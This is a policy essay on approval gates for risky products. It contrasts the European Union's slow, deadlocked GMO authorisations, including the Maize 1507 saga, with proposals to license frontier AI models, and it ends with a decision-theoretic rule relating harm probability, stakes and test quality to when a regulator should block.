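# When Overcaution Is Worth Paying For: Approval Errors in GMO Regulation and in Frontier AI

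## The two errors of an approval gate, and why GMOs and AI may differ

An approval gate is a rule that bars a company from releasing a product until an authority approves it. Governments have such gates for medicines, new types of aircraft and, in the European Union, genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which in farming are mostly crops whose DNA engineers have altered directly. Some people now want a gate for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for one, is modeled on aircraft certification and says the idea's public supporters include chief executives of AI companies.

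*Certified Safe* recounts the mass poisoning that led to America's approval gate for medicines. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, mainly for children with strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered the last 234 gallons. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

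An approval gate can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful block stops or delays a product that would have done no serious harm, as when a car inspector fails a sound car and its owner goes without it for days and perhaps pays for a needless repair. A wrongful release lets through a product that then does serious harm, as when the inspector passes a car with a failing brake line. The error asymmetry is the difference in harm between the two errors. A stricter inspector makes fewer wrongful releases but more wrongful blocks, so the garage needs a better brake test to reduce both.

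Statisticians call these errors "type I" and "type II", but which is which depends on the analyst's starting hypothesis, because a type I error is the mistaken rejection of that hypothesis. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, starts from the hypothesis that an AI innovation is harmless, so his type I error is a wrongful block. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, a study of FDA drug approvals, use "type I" for the approval of a bad product. Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, also writes about the FDA's errors but uses the labels the other way round. Advice to "minimise type I errors" taken from a drug paper could therefore mean the opposite in an AI paper.

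### The complaint about GMO regulation

Critics of GMO regulation argue that Europe's approval gate has wrongly blocked GMOs for decades and prevented almost no harm, because there was almost none to prevent. In *Science Versus Presumption in Assessing Risk*, Miller and Conko (2011) describe the assumption behind "better safe than sorry", that too much regulation does little damage, as "highly misleading". In another article, *The Stupidity Principle*, they write that excessive caution puts larger harvests, healthier food and lower use of farm chemicals at risk, in a world where by their count one and a half billion people were hungry or malnourished.

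The argument requires the risk to be small as well as the benefit large. *Policy-Led Comparative Environmental Risk Assessment of Genetically Modified Crops* (2018) cites many publications which conclude that the conceivable environmental harms of modified crops are of the same type as those of ordinary crops. A regulator should therefore compare a modified crop with the crop it would replace, rather than ask whether it is absolutely harmless. *Recovering the Original Intentions of Risk Assessment and Management* (2018) goes further and describes overwhelming evidence of benefits from certain GMOs and an absence of associated risks.

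The approval gate may also use the wrong criterion to select crops for review. Aerni (2019), in *Politicizing the Precautionary Principle*, notes that the EU's 2001 GMO directive treats genetic engineering as fundamentally different from every other way of breeding a plant, including classic mutagenesis, in which breeders induce random mutations and keep the useful ones. Aerni says scientists widely regard mutagenesis as the more uncertain of the two methods. If he is right, a crop's legal treatment depends on how it was made, which is a poor guide to its danger. Since the risk is also low, the delays, which *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* (2025) measures in decades, do harm without bringing any benefit.

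Much of this comes from people who want the technology to spread. Defenders of the European rules make an argument that does not depend on a record of injuries. *European Court of Justice ruling regarding new genetic engineering methods scientifically justified* (2018) holds that technology and natural processes interact in ways that science often understands poorly, that some harm is irreversible, and that a state which waits for conclusive proof may therefore act too late. This reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to a tomato and an AI model, so its strength in any given case depends on evidence that irreversible harm is plausible there.

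### Precaution and the principle set against it

Both camps are arguing about the precautionary principle, which developed in West Germany in the 1970s in response to acid rain and North Sea pollution. It has more than twenty definitions, and Kaivanto arranges the main ones by strictness.

The weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. It does not specify who has to prove what, but the words "cost-effective" oblige a government to count what the protection costs.

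The strong version comes from a 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It omits the reference to cost, applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. An even stricter wording from 2002 would stop an activity until science shows that the damage "will not occur". Read literally, that requires certainty. Kaivanto observes that it is a higher standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in American criminal courts.

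Like the strong version, an approval gate puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but it need not set the same impossible standard. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator writes a list of specific requirements while a model is in training, the company plans experiments to meet each one, and a model that passes may be released under stated conditions. GMO advocates complain of bearing the burden of proof without such a list. In *The Protocol’s Illusionary Principle* (2000), Miller and Conko objected that regulators could now demand any amount and kind of testing they liked. Their example was Germany, where the government blocked commercial planting of a Novartis maize variety one day before the agriculture ministry was expected to approve it.

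Industry has responded with an "innovation principle", which the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, a group of companies, has promoted since 2013. Under it, EU institutions would fully assess how any proposed rule affects innovation. Some observers see it as a lobbying device to neutralise precaution. Kaivanto reads the wording more generously, as a demand that officials count the losses from wrongful blocks. Read that way, he finds it compatible with the weak precautionary principle, because a government following either one has to add up the losses from both errors.

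The stronger versions do conflict. Castro and McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in 2019 that policymakers should reject precaution for AI altogether. They drew on the writer Adam Thierer's "permissionless innovation", which allows new technology by default unless someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and leaves other problems for later. Kaivanto argues that each side in this conflict treats one kind of loss as something no amount of the other kind can outweigh, so no calculation can settle their disagreement.

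### How catastrophe would reverse the argument

Problems can be left for later if they can still be fixed then. Critics of the FDA rely on the same assumption. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* compares the agency's two errors and calls approving a harmful drug "self-correcting", because the victims can be identified and the cause traced. Refusing a good drug is not self-correcting, because the patients the drug would have helped never learn what they missed. Officials therefore feel little pressure to avoid that mistake, and the agency drifts towards too much caution.

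If a frontier model could do catastrophic, irreversible damage, a wrongful release would no longer correct itself, since there might be no second attempt. A wrongful block would become the less serious error, because it would only delay most of a harmless model's benefits by some months, though a late cure would come too late for some people. A delay that was pure waste for a safe crop might then be a worthwhile precaution for a frontier model, even one that turned out to be harmless, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns.

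Some scholars argue that even a very small chance of an infinite loss, such as the extinction of all life, outweighs a very large chance of a finite gain. Winter and Bullock (2026), who report this argument in *Radical Optionality*, accept its logic but doubt that it decides anything about AI, because advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have happened. With infinite stakes on both sides, the comparison gives no answer. The insurance argument is stronger when it concerns large but finite losses whose probabilities someone has tried to estimate.

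Whether Europe's experience with GMOs is a warning for AI therefore depends on how alike the two cases are. Grotto's Stanford essay *Genetically Modified Organisms*, subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", opens with a description that could fit either technology: long anticipated, largely American, full of promise for health and production, a stock villain of science fiction, and, according to some commentators, capable of planet-wide catastrophe if used carelessly or maliciously. The most important part of that description for the comparison is that most scientists and policy elites consider the technology's products safe. That agreement is much harder to claim for frontier AI, since *Certified Safe* cites researchers who stopped working on the technology to warn about it. The public mood and political setting may still be closely alike, but that would not show whether the fears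 are equally unfounded.

*Go Mobilize*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum of whether protest could bring about a pause in AI development, credits anti-GMO protesters with Europe's de facto moratorium of the late 1990s and treats their campaign as a useful precedent. It concludes that they won against powerful companies, probably without any clear early accident to point to. Success without such an accident is the most damning fact about the moratorium for someone who thinks the food risks were imaginary, but it is encouraging for someone who thinks AI could kill on a large scale before there is a clear warning.

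An exchange on LessWrong, a forum where members often discuss AI risk, shows where the reversal is weakest. In the post *An upcoming US Supreme Court case may impede AI governance*, NickGabs worried about a ruling that could give federal agencies less freedom to interpret their own mandates. He thought the ruling would probably do good in many industries, which he considered largely overregulated, but do harm in AI. Another user asked why officials who had regulated other industries so badly would do better with AI. One reply was that they may not need to, because "overregulation is preferable to underregulation" in AI, while the opposite is true in most other fields.

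One participant replied that governments "consistently regulate poorly", which is different from regulating too much. He expected many rules about AI bias and basically nothing that would stop AI from killing everyone. He added that companies adapt to rules in unintended ways, so heavy regulation might even make a catastrophe more likely. Another participant mentioned that the Federal Aviation Administration had required SpaceX to prepare a report on local events of the Mexican War and the Civil War.

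These are forum opinions without data behind them, and one reader called an example in the reply exaggerated while agreeing that regulators often have misplaced priorities. The point about priorities still holds. In the insurance argument, caution is a quantity, and AI deserves more of it than crops do. But safety also depends on what regulators are cautious about. A car inspector who is strict about paintwork but never checks the brakes makes customers wait a long time without making the roads safer.

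### What the reversal takes for granted

The argument that delay is worthwhile because AI could be catastrophic combines three questions that need separate answers: whether the risk is real, whether an approval gate lowers it, and whether a less burdensome measure would lower it as much.

Winter and Bullock compare AI with nuclear technology to address whether its risks are real. They think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people burned polluting fuels instead. Yet hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons without restriction. Whether a future AI system will be more like nuclear power or nuclear weapons is a factual question, and they suspect that people who want no regulation usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful. They also note that the comparison is imperfect because nuclear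 weapons exist, whereas AI on the scale of an industrial revolution is so far only a possibility. Much of the disagreement over precaution may therefore come from different forecasts of how powerful AI will become.

Even when a risk is real, an approval gate may not reduce it. A gate at the point of sale would have been enough in 1937, because the elixir could not poison anyone while it sat in a warehouse. An AI model can be dangerous before it goes on sale, because thieves may copy it or the developer may use it internally. *Certified Safe* would therefore require a permit before training for any model whose planned computation exceeds a large threshold. It acknowledges three difficulties with this wider gate: developers may use models without permission, reliable experiments for each safety requirement do not yet exist, and a threshold based on computation may cover safe models. Winter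 and Bullock add that if research continues in authoritarian states, restrictions in democracies may not change the long-run chance of catastrophe.

Even if an approval gate works, a less burdensome policy might work as well. Winter and Bullock, both of the Institute for Law & AI, propose one they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy rules for now and build the capacity to impose good ones quickly, by hiring scarce experts, securing access to information about new models and passing flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on this, and say that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted money would be worth funding. This is the insurance argument again, except that the protection requires tax revenue instead of months of delay.

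The plan's weakness is timing, because the capacity to block a dangerous model protects people only if an authority uses it before release. Winter and Bullock themselves note that institutions have judged exponential change badly. The International Energy Agency, for example, predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off. They accept that preparation may one day not be enough, and write that substantive regulation could be necessary if very powerful AI were imminent and dire risks to public safety were already showing.

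## What the European GMO record shows

Critics say Europe's GMO rules delay approvals by years and add almost no safety. To judge this claim, we need to know which steps in the approval procedure cause the delay.

A company that wants to sell a modified crop in the EU sends a dossier to the authority of one member state, which forwards it to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks. The company can apply to import the crop as food and animal feed, or to grow it. If it applies to grow the crop, EFSA also examines effects on the environment. EFSA checks that the dossier is complete and then aims to publish an opinion within six months. According to EFSA's *Assessment of genetically modified soybean DAS‐44406 × FG72*, the six months start only when EFSA declares the dossier valid, and EFSA extends the period whenever it asks the applicant for more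 information.

After the opinion, the public has 30 days to comment, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has three months from receiving the opinion to propose a decision to a standing committee of officials from every member state. The committee needs a qualified majority to accept or reject the proposal. As the political scientists Mühlböck and Tosun explain, that means 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches that majority, the result is "no opinion". The Commission may then amend its proposal or take it to an Appeal Committee, where the member states vote again under similar rules. After a second "no opinion", the Commission has to decide alone and has no deadline.

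Formally, a deadlocked vote does not count as refusal of a crop. The Commission has said that in practice it then has little choice but to authorise the product. But it can delay the decision, and many governments would like it to. Gridlock here means delay or refusal that comes from the decision procedure rather than from any finding about the product.

### Maize 1507

The best-documented case is maize 1507, an insect-resistant maize that the American company Pioneer, part of DuPont, sold as Herculex. It kills the larvae of the European corn borer by making Cry1F, a protein from a soil bacterium, and it tolerates the herbicide glufosinate. In 2001, Pioneer applied for permission to grow it in the EU. According to ARC2020, the company had to modify the application in December 2002 because the EU had since changed its law.

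Weimer and Pisani (2014) trace what happened next in *The EU Adventures of 'Herculex'*. EFSA published a favourable opinion in 2005 and five more by the end of 2012, mostly because the Commission kept sending the question back with objections from national authorities and independent scientists. Pioneer sued the Commission in 2007 for failing to put a proposal to the member states. The Commission produced one in 2009, and the committee reached no majority for or against it. The rules then required the Commission to send the proposal to the Council, where national ministers vote, but it did not. Pioneer sued again in 2010. In September 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The ministers received the proposal that November, twelve years after the application.

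The Council considered the maize in February 2014. Nineteen states opposed it, five supported it and four abstained, although the minister who held the Council presidency described this as an expression of intentions and not a formal vote. Votes in the Council were weighted by population, and Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015) list the weights in *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*. By those weights, the opponents held 210 of 352 votes, fifty short of the 260 they needed to reject the crop. The four states that abstained, Germany, Belgium, Portugal and the Czech Republic, held another 65, so the application would have failed if they had all voted no.

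The vote produced no qualified majority either way, so the law obliged the Commission to authorise the maize, as EUbusiness' *EU policies on the cultivation and imports of GMOs* (2013) had explained beforehand. Twelve national ministers wrote to the Commission asking it to withdraw the proposal instead. In January 2017 the member states' committee voted on 1507 again and still reached no qualified majority, according to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017). By late 2024, 23 years after Pioneer applied, maize 1507 still lacked permission for commercial growing in the EU, and only one other modified crop had it.

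The one crop was MON810, an older maize that resists the same insect. Meunier (2024), in *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised*, explains why it is still allowed. Its ten-year authorisation dates from 1998, and a request for renewal followed in 2007. The Commission has never answered that request, and under EU law the old authorisation stays valid until it does. Gridlock preserves the status quo, which is not always the cautious option, so it has kept MON810 in Europe's fields while keeping out another borer-resistant maize.

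### How long approval takes

Most figures in circulation come from industry. *The EU's GM crop conundrum* (Garcia-Alonso, Novillo and colleagues, 2022) comes from employees of Bayer, BASF, Syngenta, Corteva and the trade association CropLife Europe, together with a consultant whom CropLife Europe pays, and it declares their financial interest. It reports that EFSA's opinion takes almost five years from submission, although the law allows six months. The political stage can add another year, bringing the total for an import authorisation to almost six years. The average in Australia, Canada, the United States and Brazil is under two years, even where the approval includes permission to grow the crop.

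The European numbers cover assessments that EFSA finished between 2011 and 2021, and come from official registers and were reviewed by CropLife Europe's members. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues left out some very slow cases because something other than the assessment system may have caused the delay, so the true average is probably higher. But the contrast between six months and five years is partly an artefact, because only the five-year figure includes the completeness check, which has taken some applicants 15 months or more, and the time that companies spend answering EFSA's questions. *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops* (Garcia-Alonso, Alcalde and colleagues, 2025), a later article by largely the same group, puts the European average at four years and cites the 2022 paper for it, although the 2022 paper gives almost six.

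The comparison with America also depends on whether field trials count as part of approval. *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops in the United States and the EU* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) reports a European mean of 1,763 days, just under five years, for 1996 to 2015. Its American mean from 1998 onwards was longer, at 2,467 days, because it treats field trials as the first step of American approval. The American government's review alone was much faster than the European process, averaging 5.9 months in the late 1990s and 13.6 months in the early 2000s, according to an earlier count quoted by Phillipson and Smyth.

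Two recent European cases have gone faster than the industry's average, though two are too few to show a trend. Corteva applied to import DP51291 maize in January 2023, and EFSA issued a favourable opinion in November 2024, about 22 months later, according to European Commission (2025) correspondence. European Parliament records show that another Corteva maize, submitted in March 2023, was authorised for import in 2026.

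The most useful document for measuring gridlock is a decision by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, because it measures delays after EFSA has finished its work. Three trade associations had complained about twenty applications to import modified food and feed. They calculated that the Commission had taken about 16 months on average to send its proposals to the standing committee, where the law allows three, and then another three and a half months to decide after the Appeal Committee had deadlocked. One renewal had waited 53 months. The Commission admitted missing the deadline and cited translations, consultations over the summer holidays and the value of holding two committee meetings, although the law did not require two.

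The Ombudsman closed the case in January 2016 with a finding of maladministration. She accepted that the Commission was in a difficult position, since member states systematically failed to give it an opinion, but held that this did not excuse it from a legal deadline. She also called the problem systemic. During her inquiry the Commission decided nineteen of the twenty applications, and the company behind the last asked to withdraw it. Nobody contested the outcomes, so for these products the months between EFSA's opinion and the decision look like waste, though they are a small part of the six years.

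### Why the votes deadlock

EU governments usually agree by the time they vote, and a typical Council decision is unanimous or nearly so. GMOs are an exception. In their 2015 paper Smart and colleagues collected the votes from 2003 to 2015 on 50 modified crop lines, which came to 61 ballots in the standing committee and 57 in the Council or the Appeal Committee. They found a qualified majority exactly once, in the standing committee. (Mühlböck and Tosun say that it has never happened.)

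They then used logistic regression, a method for estimating what makes a yes vote more or less likely, to test whether a vote depended on the crop or on the country casting it. Wesseler, Smart and Blum's *Authorising Genetically Engineered Crops* reports that the country's identity was the most significant factor and that the crop's characteristics had no influence on the outcome. For example, Austria always voted against, while Finland always voted in favour.

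The study covers only crops that EFSA had already declared safe, and among these, differences in plant and trait hardly affected how governments voted. This falls somewhat short of showing that the blocks were baseless, meaning that they would have happened whatever the evidence on risk had shown, because the study doesn't show how the same governments would have voted on a crop that EFSA had found dangerous.

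Mühlböck and Tosun found that ministers from countries where the public worried more about GMOs were less likely to vote for them. Ministers from green parties were more likely to vote against, while those from agrarian parties voted according to the structure of their country's farming. The Commission, quoted by the Ombudsman, says that governments sometimes give scientific reasons but more often reflect "the societal debate in their country". Public debate is a respectable reason for a vote in a democracy, but further safety data will not change a vote based on it.

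The EU nevertheless tried requiring more safety data, partly in the hope that governments would trust EFSA's opinions more. A 2013 regulation made EFSA's guidance on testing binding and added further requirements. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues report that the voting pattern stayed essentially the same while applications took longer to prepare. The regulation obliges companies to feed every new single-trait crop to rats for 90 days, although EFSA had advised that such a study makes sense only where there is a specific hazard to look for. In one case described by Garcia-Alonso and colleagues in their 2025 article, EFSA had accepted a 2002 rat study of maize 1507, but refused it for new applications in 2015 and asked for another because its guidance had changed. They also calculate that the European rules on comparing a crop's chemical composition require at least 12,800 measurements for a herbicide-tolerant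 maize, compared with 2,560 in a typical study elsewhere.

These examples come from people with a commercial interest, and companies tend to think they have supplied enough data. Still, the examples suggest that part of the delay at EFSA has the same cause as the delay at the Commission. Officials added tests to persuade governments whose objections were mostly about something else.

Another attempted remedy was a national opt-out. Since 2015, a member state has been able to ban the growing of an authorised crop on its own territory without proving a risk, which should have made opposing states more willing to let others grow it. Nineteen states had used this power for all or part of their territory by January 2017, when the committee deadlocked again over maize varieties 1507, MON810 and Bt11. European Biotechnology's *EU nations go on blocking GM crops* concluded that the opt-out had missed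 its goal.

### Were the risks imaginary?

Caution was easier to justify in 1998, when European governments stopped approving new GMOs for about six years. Nobody had been eating modified food for long, and *The evolving EU regulatory framework for precision breeding* notes that Europe had just been through a series of food crises and that the first studies reporting possible health risks from such food had appeared.

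*Genetically Engineered Crops*, published in 2016 by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, is the most thorough independent review. It found no substantiated evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than food from conventional ones. Besides animal studies and chemical analyses, the committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten much less. It found no differences in the trends for cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease or food allergies that pointed to modified food as a cause. The committee acknowledged that subtle long-term effects are hard to detect, and a comparison of whole populations can miss a small or slow effect, though it would have been unlikely to miss a large one.

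Later evidence also supports the critics' premise, at least on food safety. Researchers on two EU-funded projects, GRACE and G-TwYST, concluded in 2018 that regulators did not need to keep requiring untargeted animal feeding studies for every new modified plant. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues wrote in 2025 that hundreds of assessments by regulators worldwide have found modified crops as safe as their conventional counterparts. This is an industry claim, but on food safety it matches the National Academies' findings.

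The environmental record is less favorable. The National Academies committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental damage, but it reported that weeds in many places had evolved resistance to glyphosate, the herbicide that many modified crops tolerate, and called this a major agricultural problem. Some insects had also become resistant to the crops' built-in toxins where farmers neglected measures to prevent resistance. Resistance costs farmers money and may lead to more spraying, but it does not make food unsafe. It depends on how farmers use a crop as well as on how breeders made it.

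Maize 1507 raised a concern of this kind, and here the slow procedure did uncover possible risks. In 2005 EFSA had written that the crop "will not have adverse effects" on health or the environment. In 2008 it dismissed eleven independent studies as adding nothing new. Then Testbiotech, a German group critical of GMOs, objected that EFSA was judging the maize by analogy with other insect-resistant crops. EFSA looked again and in 2011 estimated that 1507 pollen contained about 350 times as much of its toxin, Cry1F, as MON810 pollen contained of its own. It now saw a possible danger to sensitive butterflies and moths, and a risk that corn borers would evolve resistance. It still thought the maize unlikely to raise safety concerns, provided that growers followed a plan to slow resistance and the butterflies were monitored.

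Weimer and Pisani credit pressure from national authorities, outside scientists and the Commission for this more careful answer. Some of the delay may also have been useful. EFSA published the pollen estimate while the Commission was unlawfully delaying its proposal to the ministers. Had the Commission sent the proposal on time, farmers might have planted 1507 under weaker conditions. But this was luck, because the Commission was not waiting for pollen data and could have asked for them in 2005. It also did nothing with the finding for another two years, until the court forced it to act.

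Economic and ethical objections to GMOs don't depend on whether the food is safe. Some people oppose patents on seeds, the power of a few large companies, or the threat that modified crops pose to organic farms. The approval process may even add to the power of large companies. Industry estimates that a single European food and feed approval costs between €11 million and €16.7 million, which is usually more than a university or small breeder can pay, though a large company can.

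### Imports went ahead

European governments let in modified food and feed, which suggests that they did not fear for their citizens' health. In November 2013 the EU allowed 49 GMOs for food or feed, but its farmers were growing only one. Bionity's *EU Approves Pioneer Hi-Bred International's Biotech Maize for Food* (2006) reported that maize 1507 was cleared for import as animal feed in November 2005 and for food in March 2006. European farmers still could not plant it for years afterward.

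The reason is mainly economic. According to *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing*, the EU grows about 5% of the soybeans it needs, and its main suppliers, the United States, Brazil and Argentina, grow almost only genetically modified ones. Without imports, the EU's livestock industry would be short of protein.

Allowing imports of modified crops while blocking their cultivation is a coherent response to environmental worries, because butterflies encounter a crop's pollen only where it grows. It does not address worries about food, since the approval process did not keep modified crops out of the European food chain. The environmental case also does not explain the bans that eight countries imposed on growing MON810, since EFSA found no scientific basis for any of the national bans that governments submitted to it.

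### What the delay cost

The most quoted estimate of forgone benefit concerns Golden Rice, which was engineered to supply vitamin A to people whose diets lack it. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) calculated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because it went a decade without the rice. They assumed that the rice was ready for farmers early in the 2000s and that people at risk would have eaten it. Stone and Glover (2016), who studied rice growing in the Philippines, replied that breeders were still struggling to put the trait into varieties that yielded as well as the ones farmers already had, and that regulators and activists were not the main obstacle.

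If Stone and Glover are right, much of the loss came from plant breeding and would have occurred even without an approval requirement. The rice also did not need approval from Brussels. Europe does influence regulation abroad, and *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* describes African governments that adopted the European approach and drove modified crops out of their economies. But this influence is indirect, so India's lost years cannot simply be attributed to European regulation.

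Brookes (2022), an agricultural economist whose work the industry often cites, estimated that modified crops raised farmers' income worldwide by $261 billion between 1996 and 2020. He took the effects on yields and costs from published studies and applied them to the area planted. His figure covers adopters' gains and doesn't measure what Europeans lost. The modified crops that sell best elsewhere are soybeans, maize and cotton, and of these Europe grows only maize on a large scale.

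The uptake of MON810 gives a rough idea of how much European farmers wanted it. In 2012 it covered 1.35% of the EU's maize area, and about nine-tenths of that was in Spain. National bans explain some of the low uptake elsewhere, but farmers in Slovakia, which had no ban, planted only 189 hectares. Borers may have been less of a problem there, or buyers may not have wanted the grain.

Research also moved away from Europe. Allmark (2025), in a student thesis, documents a steep decline in European field trials since the 1990s while American trials continued steadily, and links the decline to higher compliance costs, longer approvals and legal uncertainty. The German chemical company BASF announced in 2012 that it would move its plant science division to the United States. Policy Options attributes the decision partly to BASF's 13-year wait for approval of a modified potato, and puts Europe's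 loss at several hundred jobs. In 2013, Monsanto withdrew six applications to grow sugar beet and maize, according to the campaign site GMWatch. Testbiotech (2022) reported that in 2021, for the first time since EFSA began work, no company applied to import a new modified plant.

BASF's potato shows that the approval process was not to blame for all of this. The Commission authorised the potato in 2010, but five countries banned it, and by 2012 nobody in the EU was growing it. A faster process would have brought it to the same hostile market several years sooner. The approval process surely discouraged investment, but so did public opinion, which also shaped the process. None of these studies separates the two effects well enough to estimate the cost of delay alone.

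### What changed in 2026

The EU has since dropped its strict approval process for some gene-edited plants. In June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a regulation on new genomic techniques (NGTs), EUbusiness reported. These are mostly forms of gene editing, which changes a plant's DNA at chosen places and need not add genes from another species. David Zaruk, a critic of the European rules, describes the regulation's two categories in Seed World's *After the NGT Regulation, Time to Rationalise the GMO Directive*. A plant counts as NGT-1, and is exempt from the strict process, if it contains no foreign genetic material and breeders could have produced it by conventional means. Other edited plants count as NGT-2 and stay under the GMO directive of 2001.

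For NGT-1 plants, this removes most of the burden critics complain about. It also moves the law closer to the scientific argument that a regulator should compare a new crop with ordinary ones. The regulation changes nothing for older kinds of GMO, including maize 1507 with its bacterial gene, which still require EFSA's long assessment, a qualified-majority vote and a final decision by the Commission. In the same month, the member states again failed to reach a majority on a modified soybean, so the Commission authorised its import.

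Zaruk expects the old conflicts to return in the new system. He says governments will vote on whether a plant qualifies as NGT-1, and campaigners will concentrate on traits that compete with organic farming. If he is right about the procedure, a familiar coalition could deadlock that vote too. He opposes the directive, and no application had yet tested his prediction.

### What a record without harm can show

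Defenders of the approval gate can argue, in reply to all the evidence on safety, that the gate is the reason nobody has come to harm. Data on approved crops cover only the crops that passed, so they cannot show how many bad ones would have reached the market without screening.

Testing caught a real hazard in at least one known case. In the 1990s Pioneer, which later developed maize 1507, put a Brazil nut gene into a soybean to make it more nutritious as animal feed. Nordlee and colleagues (1996) used blood serum and skin tests on people allergic to Brazil nuts, and found that the gene had carried a major allergen into the soybean. Pioneer abandoned the product. Researchers found the allergen before anyone bought the beans because they tested for it specifically, and years of committee votes would not have helped them find it.

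Comparing countries partly solves this problem. By 2014 the United States had approved 115 modified crops for cultivation and the EU had approved one. If Europe's extra caution had kept out dangerous food, Americans would probably have eaten some of it, but the National Academies found no sign of harm. This is good evidence that Europe's extra delay did little to make food safer. It does not show that a country could do without safety checks, because the United States, Canada, Australia and Brazil all have them.

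The number of products also limits what a clean record can prove. When *n* independent products cause no harm, a common statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3/*n* of such products are harmful. For 115 crops that is 2.6%, so the record is compatible with one dangerous product in every hundred. The true bound is looser, since many of the crops share the same few genes and a mild harm could go unnoticed. Most biologists think the real share is far lower, but they base that on how the crops differ from ordinary ones, which they could not have learned by counting uneventful approvals.

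## How probability, stakes and test quality set the point at which to block

On its own, the uneventful record of 115 American crops does not rule out a 2.6% chance that the next one is dangerous. Whether a regulator should approve a crop at that risk depends on how much damage a dangerous crop would do and how much people lose when a harmless one stays off the market. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a simple rule for weighing the two.

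### Deciding without a test

Call the probability of serious harm p, the loss from a wrongful release L, and the loss from a wrongful block B. An authority that releases the product can expect to lose p × L. An authority that blocks it can expect to lose (1 − p) × B, because a block is a mistake only when the product is harmless. To keep the average loss as small as possible, the authority should block when

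p × L > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as blocking when p is greater than B/(B + L). Nothing in the rule is specific to new technology. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives an identical one for factories, with the costs of false acceptance and false rejection in place of L and B.

If a crop has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous, the authority should block it only if a dangerous crop would do more than about 37 times as much damage as losing a harmless one. If a dangerous product would do a thousand times as much damage as losing a harmless one, the authority should block at any probability of danger above about 0.1%.

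L and B are easy to misjudge because each is a difference between two outcomes. Kaivanto defines L as the loss from releasing a harmful product minus the loss that would occur even if the authority blocked it. If a foreign company will release an equally dangerous AI model a month later, a block prevents very little of the loss, so L is small even if the total loss is catastrophic.

Blocking can also cause harm. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. Such harm raises B and lowers L, and both changes weaken the case for blocking.

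### Adding a test

Most authorities can test a product before they decide. Kaivanto models this with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a signal from noise. Each product gets a score, and harmful products tend to score higher. The likelihood ratio of a score is the probability of getting it from a harmful product divided by the probability of getting it from a harmless one. A score with a likelihood ratio of five is five times as likely to come from a harmful product. The authority should block when

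likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [B/L]

This is the earlier rule with the test result added. If the test is uninformative, every score has a likelihood ratio of one, and the two rules give the same decision.

The test's discriminating power, d′, affects how often a result changes the decision. d′ is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless products, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the test is no better than a coin toss. At d′ = 1 a randomly chosen harmful product scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 76% of the time, and at d′ = 3 it does so 98% of the time.

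Suppose the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, and harmless products average zero. If T is the likelihood-ratio threshold on the right-hand side of the rule, the authority should block any product that scores above

d′/2 + ln(T)/d′

When the test is weak, the second term has a small denominator. Unless T is close to one, this puts the cutoff far from most scores, so the authority makes nearly the same decision every time.

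Kaivanto divides the possible cases into three regions. In the blocking region, the cutoff is so low that practically every score is above it, so the authority should block the product without waiting for better science. In the releasing region, the cutoff is so high that practically every score is below it, so the authority should release the product just as promptly. In the region between them, the decision depends on the score, and he recommends waiting and monitoring. In his illustrations, the blocking and releasing regions begin roughly where fewer than three results in a thousand would change the decision.

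He identifies the blocking region with the weak precautionary principle and the releasing region with the weak innovation principle. The same calculation produces both principles, and which one applies depends on the probability, stakes and test quality.

In the blocking region, the authority blocks a product whatever the product's own test shows. The block still rests on evidence about p and L, and the authority should lift it if new research lowers the estimate of either far enough. By contrast, further safety data would not have changed most European votes on GMOs.

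For cases in the middle, Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries a product on a small scale under supervision, usually for about six months. The small scale limits L, which keeps the case out of the blocking region while officials learn more. He also counts the lost chance to decide later with a better test among the authority's losses from releasing a harmful product too early.

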